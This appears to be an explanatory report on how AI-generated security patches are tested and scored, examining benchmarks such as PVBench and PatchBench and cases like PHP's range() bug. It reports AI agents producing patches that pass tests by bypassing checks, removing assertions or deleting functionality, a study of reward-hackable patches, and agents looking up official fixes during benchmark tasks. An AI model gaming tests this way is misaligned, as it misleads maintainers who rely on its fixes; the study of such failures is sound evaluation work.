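# AI Vulnerability Repair Scores and Claims That AI Favours Cyber Defenders

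## How an AI-written security fix is tested and scored

Automated vulnerability repair is the use of software to write fixes for security flaws, and recent systems do it with large language models. Their developers report a repair score, which is the share of a set of known flaws for which the model produced a fix that passed certain tests. People who conclude from these scores that AI helps defenders more than attackers rely on several steps in between, any of which can fail. A fix can pass the tests but leave the flaw open, or close the flaw but break the software for its users. Even a sound fix must be installed before it protects anyone.

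A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that an attacker can use to crash it, read its data or run code on the machine. Many flaws receive a CVE number, which identifies them in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. An exploit is an input that uses the flaw to break the program's security. A proof of concept, or PoC, is an input or script that only has to demonstrate the flaw, for example by crashing the program. A patch is a code change meant to remove the flaw. In open-source projects, the developers who look after the code, called maintainers, write the upstream fix, which is the patch that users eventually get. *SoK*, a survey of automated repair (Li, Shezan and colleagues, 2025), notes that CVE entries usually appear after that patch. This helps researchers, because most of the flaws they collect come with a human-written patch to compare against.

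A program often crashes in a different place from the root cause, which is the mistake in the code or design that makes the attack possible. The two can even be in different functions. *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Python interpreter. Deleting an attribute called `_fields` from a built-in class and then creating an object of that class makes Python crash inside a general-purpose function that searches through sequences. That function works correctly, and the mistake is in the code that sets up new objects, which treats `_fields` as optional although Python's documentation makes it mandatory. Another survey, *SoK* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025), therefore distinguishes the lines where a vulnerability resides from the lines that have to change to fix it.

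A sanitizer is a tool that developers build into a test version of a program to report memory errors as they happen. Without one, a program may read past the end of a buffer and keep running with no visible error. Regression tests are the tests a project already had, which check that existing functions still work. An AI coding agent is a language model that can use tools to open files, run commands, edit code and look at the results, continuing until it finishes or uses up its budget.

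### From bug report to pass rate

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes the usual procedure and presents a strict version of it built around 112 past bugs from 84 open-source projects. Evaluators give the AI agent an isolated copy of the project that still contains the flaw, along with a description of the bug, often the original GitHub report. They sometimes add the proof of concept (PoC) or instructions for building and testing the project, but they withhold the project's own fix. These choices, together with the tools, time limits and grading scripts, make up the test setup.

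A toy program that Meta published in April 2025 with AutoPatchBench, its benchmark for this kind of repair, shows what the agent then has to do. A short C function copies whatever text it receives into a buffer with room for eight characters. A fuzzer, a program that feeds another program large amounts of semi-random input, sends it a long string of As. The copy runs past the end of the buffer and the program crashes. A model can use the crash report to find the faulty line and replace it with a copy that stops after seven characters and adds an end marker. The same string of As then no longer crashes the program. But sending the As again doesn't show whether the function should cut off long text without warning, which depends on what the program is for.

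Once the agent has finished, scripts rebuild the program with the patch in place and replay the PoC. Le and colleagues replay it ten times because some flaws, such as those that depend on the timing of two simultaneous operations, do not appear on every run. Their script counts a failure only when the crash tied to the flaw occurs, so a patch passes this exploit-blocking test if the program stops with an ordinary error message. The regression tests come next, and many evaluations end there. Le and colleagues then run the maintainers' test, which the project's developers wrote together with their own fix.

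| Check | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild | The patched code compiles | Whether the patch does anything useful |
| Exploit-blocking test | The known input no longer causes the crash | Whether another input reaches the same flaw, and what the program now does with this one |
| Regression tests | Functions that already had tests still work | Any behaviour for which nobody had written a test |
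| Maintainers' test | The program handles the crashing input, or one close to it, as its developers intended | Attacks and uses that the developers did not write into the test |

Evaluators calculate pass rates differently. Yu and colleagues ran each system five times on each of 209 flaws, for a total of 1,045 attempts per system. The repair tool PatchAgent, running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (released in April 2025), passed the exploit-blocking and regression tests in 798 attempts (76.4%). Le and colleagues ran their 112 bugs only once under each condition, so a single bug changes the result by almost a percentage point. Meta allowed its patch generator up to ten retries on each flaw. The generator itself compiled each candidate patch and replayed the crash, and if either step failed, it returned the error to the model for another attempt. Because the model in such a system keeps revising its patch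 to block the PoC, a high rate of blocked PoCs partly reflects the retries.

### The PHP range() bug

Yu and colleagues use one bug to show how a patch can pass testing and still be wrong. PHP is a programming language common on web servers, and its `range()` function makes lists. For example, `range(1, 3)` gives 1, 2, 3, and `range('A', 'E')` gives the letters from A to E. If either end of the range is a decimal number (a float), the list should consist of floats, according to the function's reference page at PHP.Watch, a site that documents PHP releases. So `range(9.9, '0')`, with the zero in quotation marks, is a legitimate if unusual request to count down from 9.9, but it crashed the interpreter in early releases of PHP 8.3 (bug GH-13094 in PHP's tracker).

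PHP internally labels every value with a number for its type: 5 for a float, 6 for a string, 7 for an array. When at least one argument has a label of 6 or more, `range()` should list characters if it was given two strings and numbers if it was given a mixture. It used to distinguish these cases by adding the labels. The first line below is the faulty check and the second is the developers' correction.

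```
if (start_type + end_type < 2*IS_STRING)
if (start_type < IS_STRING || end_type < IS_STRING)
```

The sum seems to have been chosen because two strings make 12, so any smaller total must include something that is not a string. The check works for a float (5) and an ordinary string (6), which make 11. But a 5 and a 7 also make 12, so PHP skipped the numeric branch, went on to list characters, and tried to read the first character of 9.9 as though the float were text. This kind of error is called type confusion. The fix checks each label separately, and because 5 is less than 6, the call correctly goes to the numeric branch.

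Published accounts of the crashing call differ from PHP's own. Yu and colleagues describe the trigger as a float combined with an array, and Le and colleagues, retelling the case, print the call as `range(9.9, [])`, with an empty array. PHP's title for the bug, in the 8.3.3 changelog at PHP.Watch, is "range(9.9, '0') causes segmentation fault", and `'0'` is a string. A real array is an unlikely cause, since PHP 8.3 adopted a proposal by Banyard (2023), in *PHP RFC*, under which `range()` rejects arrays. The 7 is most likely an internal label for a digit in quotation marks, which the function may have to treat either as a character or as a number. This matters because the crashing call is then the same as the maintainers' test.

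The AI-written patch did not change the faulty sum. It added eight lines further down, just before PHP reads the characters, to check that both arguments are strings and throw an error if either is not. Such a check is a natural response to a crash report that points to this spot.

Both patches then went through the usual checks. Neither version crashed on the PoC. The developers' version produced a list and the AI version produced an error, but a test that only checks whether the exploit is blocked does not distinguish the two. Both also passed PHP's existing suite of about 18,700 tests. However, regression tests tend not to cover the case where the flaw occurred. Any test that sent a float and a quoted digit down the faulty path would have crashed before the patch, so a suite that passed on the vulnerable version could hardly have contained one.

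The maintainers added the missing test when they fixed the bug. It runs `range(9.9, '0')` and compares the output with the correct answer, ten floats from 9.9 down to 0.9. The maintainers' patch passes, but with the AI patch, PHP stops with a fatal error and reports that the first argument must be a valid string.

Throwing an error is sometimes the right response. Another case from Yu and colleagues concerns a Python function, `sys.remote_exec`, that crashed when its second argument was `None`. The maintainers' test requires an error because `None` makes no sense as that argument. A crash shows that a program mishandled an input, but not whether the program should have accepted it. A model has to work that out from the documentation or the surrounding code, and doing so does not improve its score on a PoC replay.

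### A wrong patch is not always an open hole

The AI patch for `range()` is bad, but no one has shown that it is insecure. It prevents 9.9 from being misread as text, and an attacker who sends the old input gets an error message. However, some users' scripts now stop when they make a legitimate call. This is a behaviour-changing fix, a patch that alters what the software does with legitimate input in a way its maintainers did not intend. An incomplete fix is a patch that blocks the known attack but leaves another way to exploit the same flaw, which users may not notice.

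The Python `_fields` bug comes closer to this second kind of failure. The AI patch added a check inside the search function, where the crash occurred, but Python still created the malformed objects that led to it. Yu and colleagues warn that this may leave related problems open, though they do not produce a second attack. Their example from LLVM, a toolkit for building compilers, has a more definite weakness. The AI patch was meant to catch an addition whose result was too large for its type by testing whether the total was smaller than the starting value. C++ compilers may assume that such overflows never happen and leave the test out of the compiled program.

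Li and colleagues set three conditions for an effective security patch: it must fix the flaw, introduce no new ones and preserve the program's existing behaviour. An incomplete fix fails the first condition, and the `range()` patch fails the third. Hu and colleagues use "plausible patch" for one that has passed validation but may not fix the vulnerability, because the validation was not thorough enough. Human developers also release bad patches. A study that Li and colleagues cite found that about 12% of security patches were defective, with 7% not fully fixing their target and 5% introducing a new vulnerability.

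Le and colleagues would rather have no patch than one that blocks the PoC but damages part of a feature, because such a patch gives false assurance and hides the underlying vulnerability. That criticism is fair for an incomplete fix but too harsh for the `range()` patch, which leaves no hidden vulnerability for an attacker to exploit. An administrator under attack might gladly install that patch for a week, though a maintainer would still be right to reject it. The maintainers' test cannot distinguish a patch that breaks a feature from one that leaves a hole, because both can fail it. Somebody has to read the patch or attack it to find out which problem it has.

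### Comparing texts and asking experts

Earlier systems such as VulRepair and VulMaster scored a patch by its resemblance to the upstream fix instead of by replaying tests. Exact match required every character to be the same, BLEU-4 counted short runs of words and symbols that the two texts shared, and CodeBLEU also compared syntax and how data moves through the code. Resemblance is a poor guide to whether a patch works. In the `range()` correction, if a model had written `&&` (and) where the developers wrote `||` (or), its line would have differed from theirs by two characters and PHP would have crashed as before. These scores also often penalise correct patches for being written differently. Yu and colleagues cite research in which about a quarter of correct patches did the same thing as the developers' patch in different code.

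In principle, expert readers make neither mistake. Li and colleagues found manual checking in 56 of the 79 repair papers they reviewed, which date from 2006 to September 2024. Manual checking works well when there are few sensible ways to fix a flaw. For instance, when developers carry a fix over to an older version of the same software, most patches need only small adjustments. In one study, 81% changed nothing but locations or names. For flaws in general, reading is slow and expensive, so teams usually read only a sample. Yu and colleagues also found that, in the manual evaluations they surveyed, researchers never disclosed what the readers were looking for, so others cannot repeat the judgement.

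Tests can check a patch without anyone reading it, and a script can run them on thousands of patches overnight. Testing also resembles how software projects already handle human contributions, which normally have to pass the existing tests before anyone merges them. Yu and colleagues attribute the method's success to these two advantages. Its weak point is the assumption that a project's existing tests specify everything the program should do. A reviewer usually checks a human contributor's patch as well, and may know that `range()` is supposed to accept a quoted zero. Benchmarks often have no such reviewer. When Le and colleagues used the maintainers' tests in place of one, about a third of the Claude Opus 4.7 patches that had blocked the PoC failed.

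## Fixes that stop the known attack but fail stricter tests

Many security fixes come without a new test, so scoring patches against maintainers' tests requires collecting suitable flaws by hand. Yu and colleagues did this for PVBench, a benchmark of 209 flaws in 20 open-source C and C++ projects, including PHP, Python and Google's JavaScript engine V8. They went through ten years of reports and kept only flaws with a working PoC, an existing test suite and a new test from the maintainers. They left out fixes that added a feature, because the maintainers' test might check for something the unpatched program never had.

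Three repair systems, PatchAgent, San2Patch and SWE-Agent, tried to fix these flaws. Each system ran on both GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Of the 6,270 attempts, 2,952 produced a patch that blocked the proof-of-concept exploit and passed the regression tests. Of those patches, 1,250 (42.3%) then failed the maintainers' tests.

A system's pass rate on the basic tests was a poor guide to how many of its passing patches would fail the maintainers' tests. PatchAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 passed the basic tests in 83.5% of attempts, and SWE-Agent with GPT-4.1 in 14.4%. Yet about 40% of PatchAgent's passing patches and 41% of SWE-Agent's failed the maintainers' tests. Across all six pairings of system and model, this failure rate ranged from 32% to 50%.

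The flaw a system was trying to fix mattered more. For 31% of the flaws, every patch that passed the basic tests also passed the maintainers' test. For another 28%, every such patch failed, so running the same systems again would probably have produced more bad patches. Yu and colleagues conclude that repairability mostly depends on the flaw. It could also depend on the test, if the maintainers' test requires something an outsider would be unlikely to guess.

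Yu and colleagues also compared the 1,250 rejected patches with the maintainers' fixes. By their count, 680 changed the right place in the code but broke documented behaviour, as the PHP `range()` patch did, and 515 changed a different function from the one the maintainers changed. The remaining 55 used poor coding practices, such as the LLVM overflow check that a compiler may remove. PVBench can't show how many of the 1,250 left an attacker a way in, because the researchers did not try a second attack on the patched programs.

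### Two faults in one mruby patch

One AI-written patch for mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language, left the flaw open and also produced wrong results. mruby's compiler translates a program into bytecode, a compact list of instructions, which a virtual machine then executes. Both have to follow the same rule for passing arguments to a function. If there are 14 or fewer arguments, each gets its own slot; otherwise, the compiler packs them into an array that takes a single slot. The virtual machine uses the number of arguments to work out which form to expect.

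In the flaw CVE-2022-1276, the compiler got this rule wrong for certain assignments, such as replacing part of a string. When such a statement includes a keyword argument (one passed by name), that argument and the newly assigned value take up two extra places, so packing has to begin at 13 ordinary arguments (13 + 2 = 15). One line of the compiler set the count to 13 for this case, but a later line compared it with 14, so the compiler left the arguments unpacked. The virtual machine counted 15 arguments, so it treated the ordinary value in the first slot as the address of an array and read memory that it should not have.

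The maintainers corrected the comparison in the compiler. An AI agent instead patched the virtual machine, which the crash report had pointed to. The agent added a check that the first slot holds an array, which stopped the PoC from crashing the program.

*PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two faults that remained after the agent's fix. The virtual machine has several routines that read arguments, and the agent protected only one of them, so a similar assignment to part of an array, instead of a string, still reads memory out of bounds. The other fault appears when the first argument is itself an array. It passes the new check, and the virtual machine unpacks it as if it were the full argument list. The program then continues with the wrong arguments and reports no error.

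An attacker could use the unprotected routines. The wrong arguments mainly affect people running legitimate programs, and no test that looks only for crashes would find them.

### More attacks, and a correct version to compare with

PatchBench, which Shen and colleagues built at the University of Maryland, tests for both kinds of fault. It has 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects. The agent receives the code, a sanitizer report, the PoC and instructions to fix the root cause without breaking the program. It can rebuild the program and replay the PoC as often as its budget allows.

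Shen and colleagues moved each historical flaw into a newer version of its project and altered the surrounding code, so that a model could not simply repeat the old fix from memory. They prepared a reference patch for each task by hand, because some upstream commits labelled as security fixes don't fix anything. In the graphics library Skia, for example, one supposed fix only changed the input format that the fuzzer used. The old proof of concept stopped working, but the flaw was still there.

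Two kinds of fuzzer run for ten minutes each to find other inputs that trigger the same flaw. A directed fuzzer starts from the proof of concept (PoC), follows its path through the program partway, then branches off. This produces a median of 33 new crashing inputs per flaw. The project's ordinary fuzzer explores more widely and adds a median of four.

The fuzzers also produce many harmless inputs, so Shen and colleagues run every input on the vulnerable program and on a copy with the reference patch. If an input causes the reported crash only in the vulnerable program, they add it to a set of attacks that includes the PoC. If it causes no memory error in either, they count it as harmless.

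The agent's patch then has to pass four checks:

1. None of the crashing inputs may cause a sanitizer error. Apart from the PoC, these are held-out attacks, meaning that the agent never saw them.
2. None of the harmless inputs may cause a sanitizer error.
3. The program must produce the same output on harmless inputs as the copy with the reference patch. Depending on the program, the output may be decoded values, generated files or the return value of a function. Inputs whose output varies between runs of the reference copy don't count.
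4. The program must pass every project test that the reference copy passes.

PatchBench and PVBench miss different faults. PatchBench compares outputs only for inputs that were harmless before the patch. For an input that used to crash the program, it accepts either an error message or a correct answer. The PHP `range()` patch could therefore pass the first three checks, because the legitimate call it rejects is also the one that used to crash. PatchBench would catch this fault only if the project's own tests covered that call. PVBench does catch it, but has no equivalent of the 33 extra attacks.

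### Results on PatchBench

Shen and colleagues tested 11 combinations of agent and model. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, Claude Code is Anthropic's, and OpenHands is an open-source agent that can run models from different companies. Atlantis is a dedicated security system from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. The table covers six of the combinations and shows the percentage of tasks on which each one passed each group of checks.

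| Agent and model | Blocked the PoC | Blocked all crashing inputs | Passed all behaviour checks | Passed everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2 | 81.7 | 70.9 | 59.2 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1 | 81.2 | 70.0 | 58.2 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7 | 75.6 | 68.1 | 56.8 |
| Atlantis, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.0 | 70.9 | 66.7 | 48.4 |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9 | 61.0 | 64.8 | 44.1 |
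| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2 | 70.0 | 56.8 | 42.3 |
| Average of all 11 | 83.1 | 65.9 | 63.4 | 45.3 |

On average, the agents blocked the PoC on 83.1% of tasks but passed every check on 45.3%, so by this standard the PoC score overstated their success by a factor of 1.83. The PoC score also ranked the agents in the wrong order. OpenHands with GPT-5 had the fourth-highest PoC score but came eighth on the full set of checks, below OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had blocked the PoC on far fewer tasks.

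Most agents had a spending limit of $5 per task. Raising the limit to $25 improved the score of Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol only slightly, from 59.2% to 61.5%. Of the 213 tasks, 67 were not solved by any agent.

The 1.83 figure combines patches that left the flaw open with patches that changed the program's behaviour. On the crashing inputs alone, the average falls from 83.1% to about 65.9%, so the PoC score is too high by a factor of about 1.26. Out of every 100 patches that blocked the PoC, about 21 let another crashing input through, and roughly 25 more blocked every attack in the set but failed a behaviour check. The 1.83 factor is more relevant to a maintainer deciding whether to accept AI patches, while 1.26 is more useful for estimating how often a known attack has a close variant that still works.

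That smaller factor is probably too low, because some of the patches that failed only on behaviour had not removed the flaw. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol produced 18 patches that failed only the output comparison. Shen and colleagues read all 18 and concluded that none had fixed the vulnerability. In 15 cases Codex had changed code downstream of the mistake, and in three it had added a check that rejected too much. Counting all 18 as security failures would lower Codex's success rate on the crashing inputs from 81.7% to about 73%.

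These 18 are not proven holes. Shen and colleagues do not report a new crashing input for any of them, and a check that rejects too much may well keep attackers out. But the fuzzing lasted only 20 minutes, and an attacker with a week might find inputs that it missed.

### How the patches went wrong

The most common failure was a check near the crash that covered too little. It accounted for 41 of the 81 patches from Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol that blocked the PoC but failed a stricter test. The figures were similar for Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 (47 of 87) and OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash (39 of 72). In RDKit, a chemistry toolkit, Codex enlarged an array just before the line where it overflowed, but other inputs still carried the same bad values into different arrays further on.

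Some patches blocked every crashing input but left the program giving wrong results, because the agent had worked around the mistake instead of correcting it. Assimp, a library for loading 3D models, had a loop that sometimes skipped a face of the model without advancing its counter. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter, which prevented the overflow, but the program now returned a different number of faces and a different layout.

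Agents also removed the code that crashed. Sometimes that is the right repair, for example when a program releases the same piece of memory twice and the second release should be removed. But in nDPI, a library that identifies network traffic, the competition system Buttercup (running on GPT-5.6 Sol) eliminated an overflow by deleting the entire block that extracts metadata from TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. The library could no longer extract that metadata.

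The remaining pattern was a check so broad that it rejected valid input. Shen and colleagues found this less often, since agents usually made their checks too narrow. The researchers give full counts only for the incomplete local checks. For the other patterns, they give numbers only for the 18 Codex patches, of which 15 worked around the mistake and three had checks that were too broad.

The categories do not match the test results exactly. The percentages for Codex imply that 33 of its 81 failed patches let through another crashing input, but Shen and colleagues put 41 in the group with incomplete local checks. At least eight of those 41 must have blocked every attack in the set and failed on behaviour instead.

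### Did PatchBench pick unusually hard flaws?

Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose upstream fix lies outside the functions listed in the crash report. A check at the crash site is especially likely to be wrong for these flaws. In SEC-bench, an older benchmark that includes the mruby case, only 92 of 300 tasks had a fix outside the listed functions. Codex's fix rate on an ordinary mixture of C and C++ flaws would therefore probably be higher than the 59.2% measured here.

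But agents also fail often on flaws that weren't selected in this way, such as those in PVBench. Maintainers' tests rejected 42.3% of the PVBench patches that had passed the basic tests. That study used old models, so its results may not apply to newer ones.

Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) is a better test of the objection. The team, which built Atlantis, used 63 flaws that the organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge had planted in 24 open-source projects for the final. Team Atlanta says the set covers a range of projects and flaw types and was not chosen to be difficult to repair.

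The team ran ten combinations of agent and model, using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, GPT-5.2 Codex, GPT-5.3 Codex and Gemini 3 Pro. Each agent had up to three attempts at a flaw and received the error messages if its patch failed to compile, the patch failed the project's tests or the program still crashed. Members of the team then read the patches that passed. They found that about 20% of the best combination's passing patches were wrong, as were about 40% of the weakest combination's.

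For comparison, 39% of the PoC-blocking patches from Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol failed on PatchBench. The difference suggests that PatchBench's selection raises the failure rate, but it doesn't measure by how much, because the two figures come from different models and methods and Team Atlanta's patches had already passed the project's tests. Even so, on a broader set of flaws, about one in five passing patches from the best combination were wrong.

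Team Atlanta also found both faults in the mruby patch. Of 145 wrong patches, 55 altered or broke what the program did, 38 treated the symptom instead of the root cause, and 28 had a check that was missing or too weak. Some patches appear in more than one group.

Other patches didn't account for what an attacker controls. With a flaw planted in the network analyser Wireshark, the program trusted a length taken from the incoming packet, and many agents' patches still used that length. For a variant of a flaw in the Java logging library Log4j, many agents restricted the protocols that a dangerous lookup feature could use, but the right fix was to turn the feature off.

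### Good patches that fail and bad ones that pass

A maintainers' test can reject a valid fix if it accepts only one particular response. Several tests in PVBench could do this. For example, a test in the XML library libxml2 compares the program's error message with a stored copy, so a patch that rejected the same file in different words would fail. Yu and colleagues sorted all 1,250 rejected patches into three kinds of fault, with no category for valid patches, so their figures don't measure how often this happened.

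*I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (2026), a small benchmark of 20 flaws in Python projects, gives an idea of the size of the problem. Many of the upstream fixes had no tests, so Claude Sonnet wrote tests from the security advisory and the fix. Five of these tests rejected valid alternative fixes. Correcting them raised each model's score by three to seven percentage points and left the ranking unchanged. After the correction, the best model, GPT-5.5, still succeeded in only 50% of its runs.

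In PVBench, 47.1% of all attempts passed the basic tests and 27.1% also passed the maintainers' test, so 42% of the patches that passed the basic tests failed the stricter one. If the maintainers' tests were unfair to the same degree as those in the Python benchmark, correcting for this would add three to seven points to the 27.1% and reduce the share of failing patches to between 28% and 36%. This is a rough estimate, since tests written by a model may be wrong more or less often than tests written by maintainers. Still, unfair tests would have to be much more common in PVBench than in the Python benchmark to account for most of the failures.

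The upstream fix can be wrong too. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) examined flaws that let people reach data or functions they should not have access to. The official patches for CVE-2022-4684 and CVE-2022-4803 did not block the PoC, while some AI patches for the same flaws blocked it and passed the functional tests. In another case, an AI patch happened to protect a second, previously unknown route to the same flaw. A test that required agreement with the maintainers' fix would have failed the better patch.

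PatchBench is less exposed to this problem because Shen and colleagues checked the reference patches by hand. They also read the 18 Codex patches that failed only the output comparison and found none that it had wrongly rejected. That review did not cover other agents' patches or patches that failed the project's tests.

Strict tests also let bad patches through. Yu and colleagues read the 1,702 patches that passed the maintainers' tests and found that 74.4% matched the developers' fix in meaning, which required changing the same function, using equivalent logic and being equally efficient. Another 15.5% worked but were slower or clumsier. One of these fixed a bug in which PHP looked in memory for the value of a "virtual" property, which has no stored value. The maintainers made PHP skip such properties, while the AI patch checked that the memory position was within limits.

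The remaining 172 patches, about 10%, bypassed a check instead of repairing the mistake. Some reserved far more memory than the program needed, so that a bad index would still fall inside it. Others removed an assertion, a statement that stops the program if a condition that should always be true is false. Yu and colleagues consider these patches incorrect even though they passed every test. If they are right, 1,422 (48%) of the 2,952 patches that passed the basic tests were bad.

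On PatchBench, a manual review found that 7.1% of the passing Codex patches and 6.8% of the passing Atlantis patches left the root cause partly unfixed. Removing the roughly nine incomplete Codex patches would lower Codex's score from 59.2% to about 55%. Shen and colleagues report that the incomplete patches from both systems changed parts of the program that none of the test inputs exercised.

*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) compared Kumushi, a repair tool designed to look for root causes, with other systems on 178 C and C++ flaws. Human experts preferred Kumushi's patches to those from Codex by a margin of 20%, but the automatic checks did not show this gap. A preference is weaker evidence than a working attack, and the comparison comes from Kumushi's own developers. Still, the result is consistent with the other manual reviews, in which readers kept finding faults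 in patches that had passed.

### Do newer models close the gap?

Le and colleagues ran three Claude models on their 112 bugs with the same agent software and instructions. None of the models received the PoC itself. The last column counts patches that blocked the PoC but did not pass the maintainers' test.

| Model | Blocked the PoC | Passed regression tests | Passed the maintainers' test | Blocked the PoC only |
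|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 38 of 87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 41 of 95 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 33 of 101 |

Le and colleagues write that the maintainers' test results improved much more slowly than the PoC results. That is true from Sonnet 4.0 to Sonnet 4.5, which brought eight more blocked PoCs but only five more passes on the maintainers' tests. From Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.7, however, the maintainers' test results improved faster, with 14 more passes compared with six more blocked PoCs. The gap between the two rates rose from 33.9 percentage points to 36.6, then fell to 29.5.

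Their reading is easier to defend when one counts the remaining failures. From the oldest model to the newest, the number of bugs on which the PoC still worked fell by more than half, from 25 to 11, while the number that failed the maintainers' test fell by less than a third, from 63 to 44. Opus 4.7 still failed that test on many bugs, but it had improved at more than stopping crashes.

Each model was run only once, so the five-bug narrowing of the gap could be partly due to chance. The last step also moves to Opus, Anthropic's larger and more expensive line, so it changes the model's size as well as its generation.

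For PatchBench, Shen and colleagues ran OpenHands with a weaker and a stronger model from each of three companies. In all three pairs, the stronger model's patches that blocked the proof-of-concept (PoC) attack were less likely to fail another check. The failure rate among these patches fell from 56% with GPT-5 to 41% with GPT-5.6 Sol, from 56% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 48% with Claude Opus 4.8, and from 46% with Gemini 3.1 Pro to 43% with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Between the two GPT models, the PoC score rose only from 96.2% to 98.1%, while the share of tasks that passed every check rose from 42.3% to 58.2%.

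In Team Atlanta's 2025 test of Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same 63 flaws, about 62% of the patches that passed the automatic checks were correct. In early 2026, the best combination reached about 80% and the weakest about 60%.

PoC scores make current models look better at repair than they are. Once the scores approach 100%, they also hide real improvement. Someone comparing GPT-5 with GPT-5.6 Sol on PoC replays alone would have seen almost no progress.

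PVBench, PatchBench and the comparison by Le and colleagues do not include the models released in autumn 2026, but Vals AI's *CyberBench leaderboard* (2026) covers some of them. On November 5, Meta's Muse Wonder led with 80.4%, followed by GPT-6 Sol with 78.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 76.3%. The score combines finding flaws with patching them, so a higher score does not necessarily mean better patches.

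Haynes (2026), writing for the security company Endor Labs, reports a wide gap between working code and secure code for two newer models. Claude Fable 5.1 passed the functional tests on 87.2% of tasks and the security tests on 37.4%. GPT-6 Astra scored 82.1% and 34.1%, both about 14 points above the previous generation. The gap resembles the one on PatchBench, but here the agents work on code that was once part of a security fix, and nobody tells them that a vulnerability exists. A model that overlooks a flaw might still repair it properly after someone reports it.

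## Higher scores without better fixes

Most repair benchmarks consist of old public flaws, so the developers' fixes are already on the internet and in the project's later history, and possibly in the model's training data. A patch that reproduces the developers' fix will normally pass both the PoC replay and the maintainers' tests. Stricter tests don't detect the copying, because the copied fix does repair the flaw. But such a patch is poor evidence that the model could repair a flaw nobody has fixed yet, which is the case defenders care about.

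### Patches the model may have seen before

SEC-bench's 300 tasks come from public flaws, and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol blocked the PoC on 97.3% of the tasks. Shen and colleagues noticed that some agent patches closely resembled the upstream fixes. In the image library OpenEXR, for example, the developers had added a boundary check with an error message. Codex added the same check in the same place, with the same return value. Its patch differed only in a comment, the wording of the message and an extra change to a loop limit.

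To count such cases, they compared patches using DiffBLEU, their adaptation of CodeBLEU. It combines four scores between 0 and 1:

```
DiffBLEU = 0.3 × tokens + 0.3 × weighted tokens + 0.2 × syntax + 0.2 × data flow
```

The token scores compare short runs of words and symbols in the changed lines, and the weighted version gives keywords such as `if` more influence. Added and removed lines are scored separately, so deleting a check doesn't look like adding one. The measure ignores comments and the text of error messages. The syntax and data-flow scores also cover nearby code that affects the changed lines.

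Shen and colleagues treat a patch as memorised if it scores above 0.75. A patch with perfect syntax and data-flow scores reaches 0.75 when its two token scores average about 0.58. To set the threshold, three security researchers read 100 patches written by the model Kimi K2.6 and judged whether each was substantially similar to the developers' version. They then did the same with 100 new patches. They judged every patch above 0.75 to be similar, but only 1.1% of those below it.

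The team ran each model alone and as an agent. Alone, the model was given the vulnerable function and could not test anything. As an agent, it had the whole project, the crash report and the PoC. The average share of patches above the threshold rose from 11% for the models alone to 25% for the agents. It rose from 8.3% to 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, from 10.7% to 27.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, and from 13.0% to 24.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash in OpenHands.

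Shen and colleagues suggest that the extra context helps a model reproduce fixes from its training data. That may be right, but an agent that can read the surrounding code and test its work should also find the correct fix more often, even if it has never seen that fix before. For a missing boundary check, there may be only one sensible repair. The researchers who set the threshold judged how similar two patches were but could not tell why they were similar. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the AI companies can inspect the training data.

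*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) shows that a model can easily produce the official fix even when asked for something else. Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to write patches that would pass the tests for 49 Python bugs without solving the problem. When the prompt didn't include the upstream fix, 28 of the 91 patches that passed were that fix. When the prompt showed the beginning of the fix as something to avoid, 6 of 141 were. Rajan's explanation is that when a fix is small, the shortest patch that passes the tests is the fix itself. Memory may also have contributed, since these bugs are public too.

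Shen and colleagues moved the old flaws into newer code for PatchBench. They reversed each upstream fix to get the change that creates the flaw, then searched the project's history for the newest version in which that change still worked. The program had to compile, crash in the same way on the PoC, and stop crashing when the old fix was applied. They then renamed variables, restructured loops, swapped blocks of code and made other changes that didn't affect the program's behaviour, until the old patch no longer fitted the code.

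After this, the share of patches above 0.75 fell to 0.0% for Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, 1.4% for Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.9% for OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Blocking memorised answers may not explain the whole drop. PatchBench also selects flaws whose cause is far from the crash, and about 40% of the patches scored zero because they changed a different part of the program from the reference patch.

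The near-copies also seem to have added little to the PoC score. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol blocked the PoC on 97.3% of SEC-bench tasks and 97.2% of PatchBench tasks, where near-copies had disappeared. The two sets contain different flaws, but an agent evidently doesn't need the upstream fix to stop one crash. Memorisation could matter more for scores based on stricter tests, since the upstream fix would pass those too. Shen and colleagues did not run their stricter checks on SEC-bench, so how much more it matters is unknown. Le and colleagues add that if agents mostly recalled upstream fixes, far fewer of their PoC-blocking patches should fail the maintainers' tests.

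### Answers the agent can look up

An agent with a web browser can look up answers it hasn't memorised. Le and colleagues describe three cases in which Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, found the official answer while working on a benchmark task.

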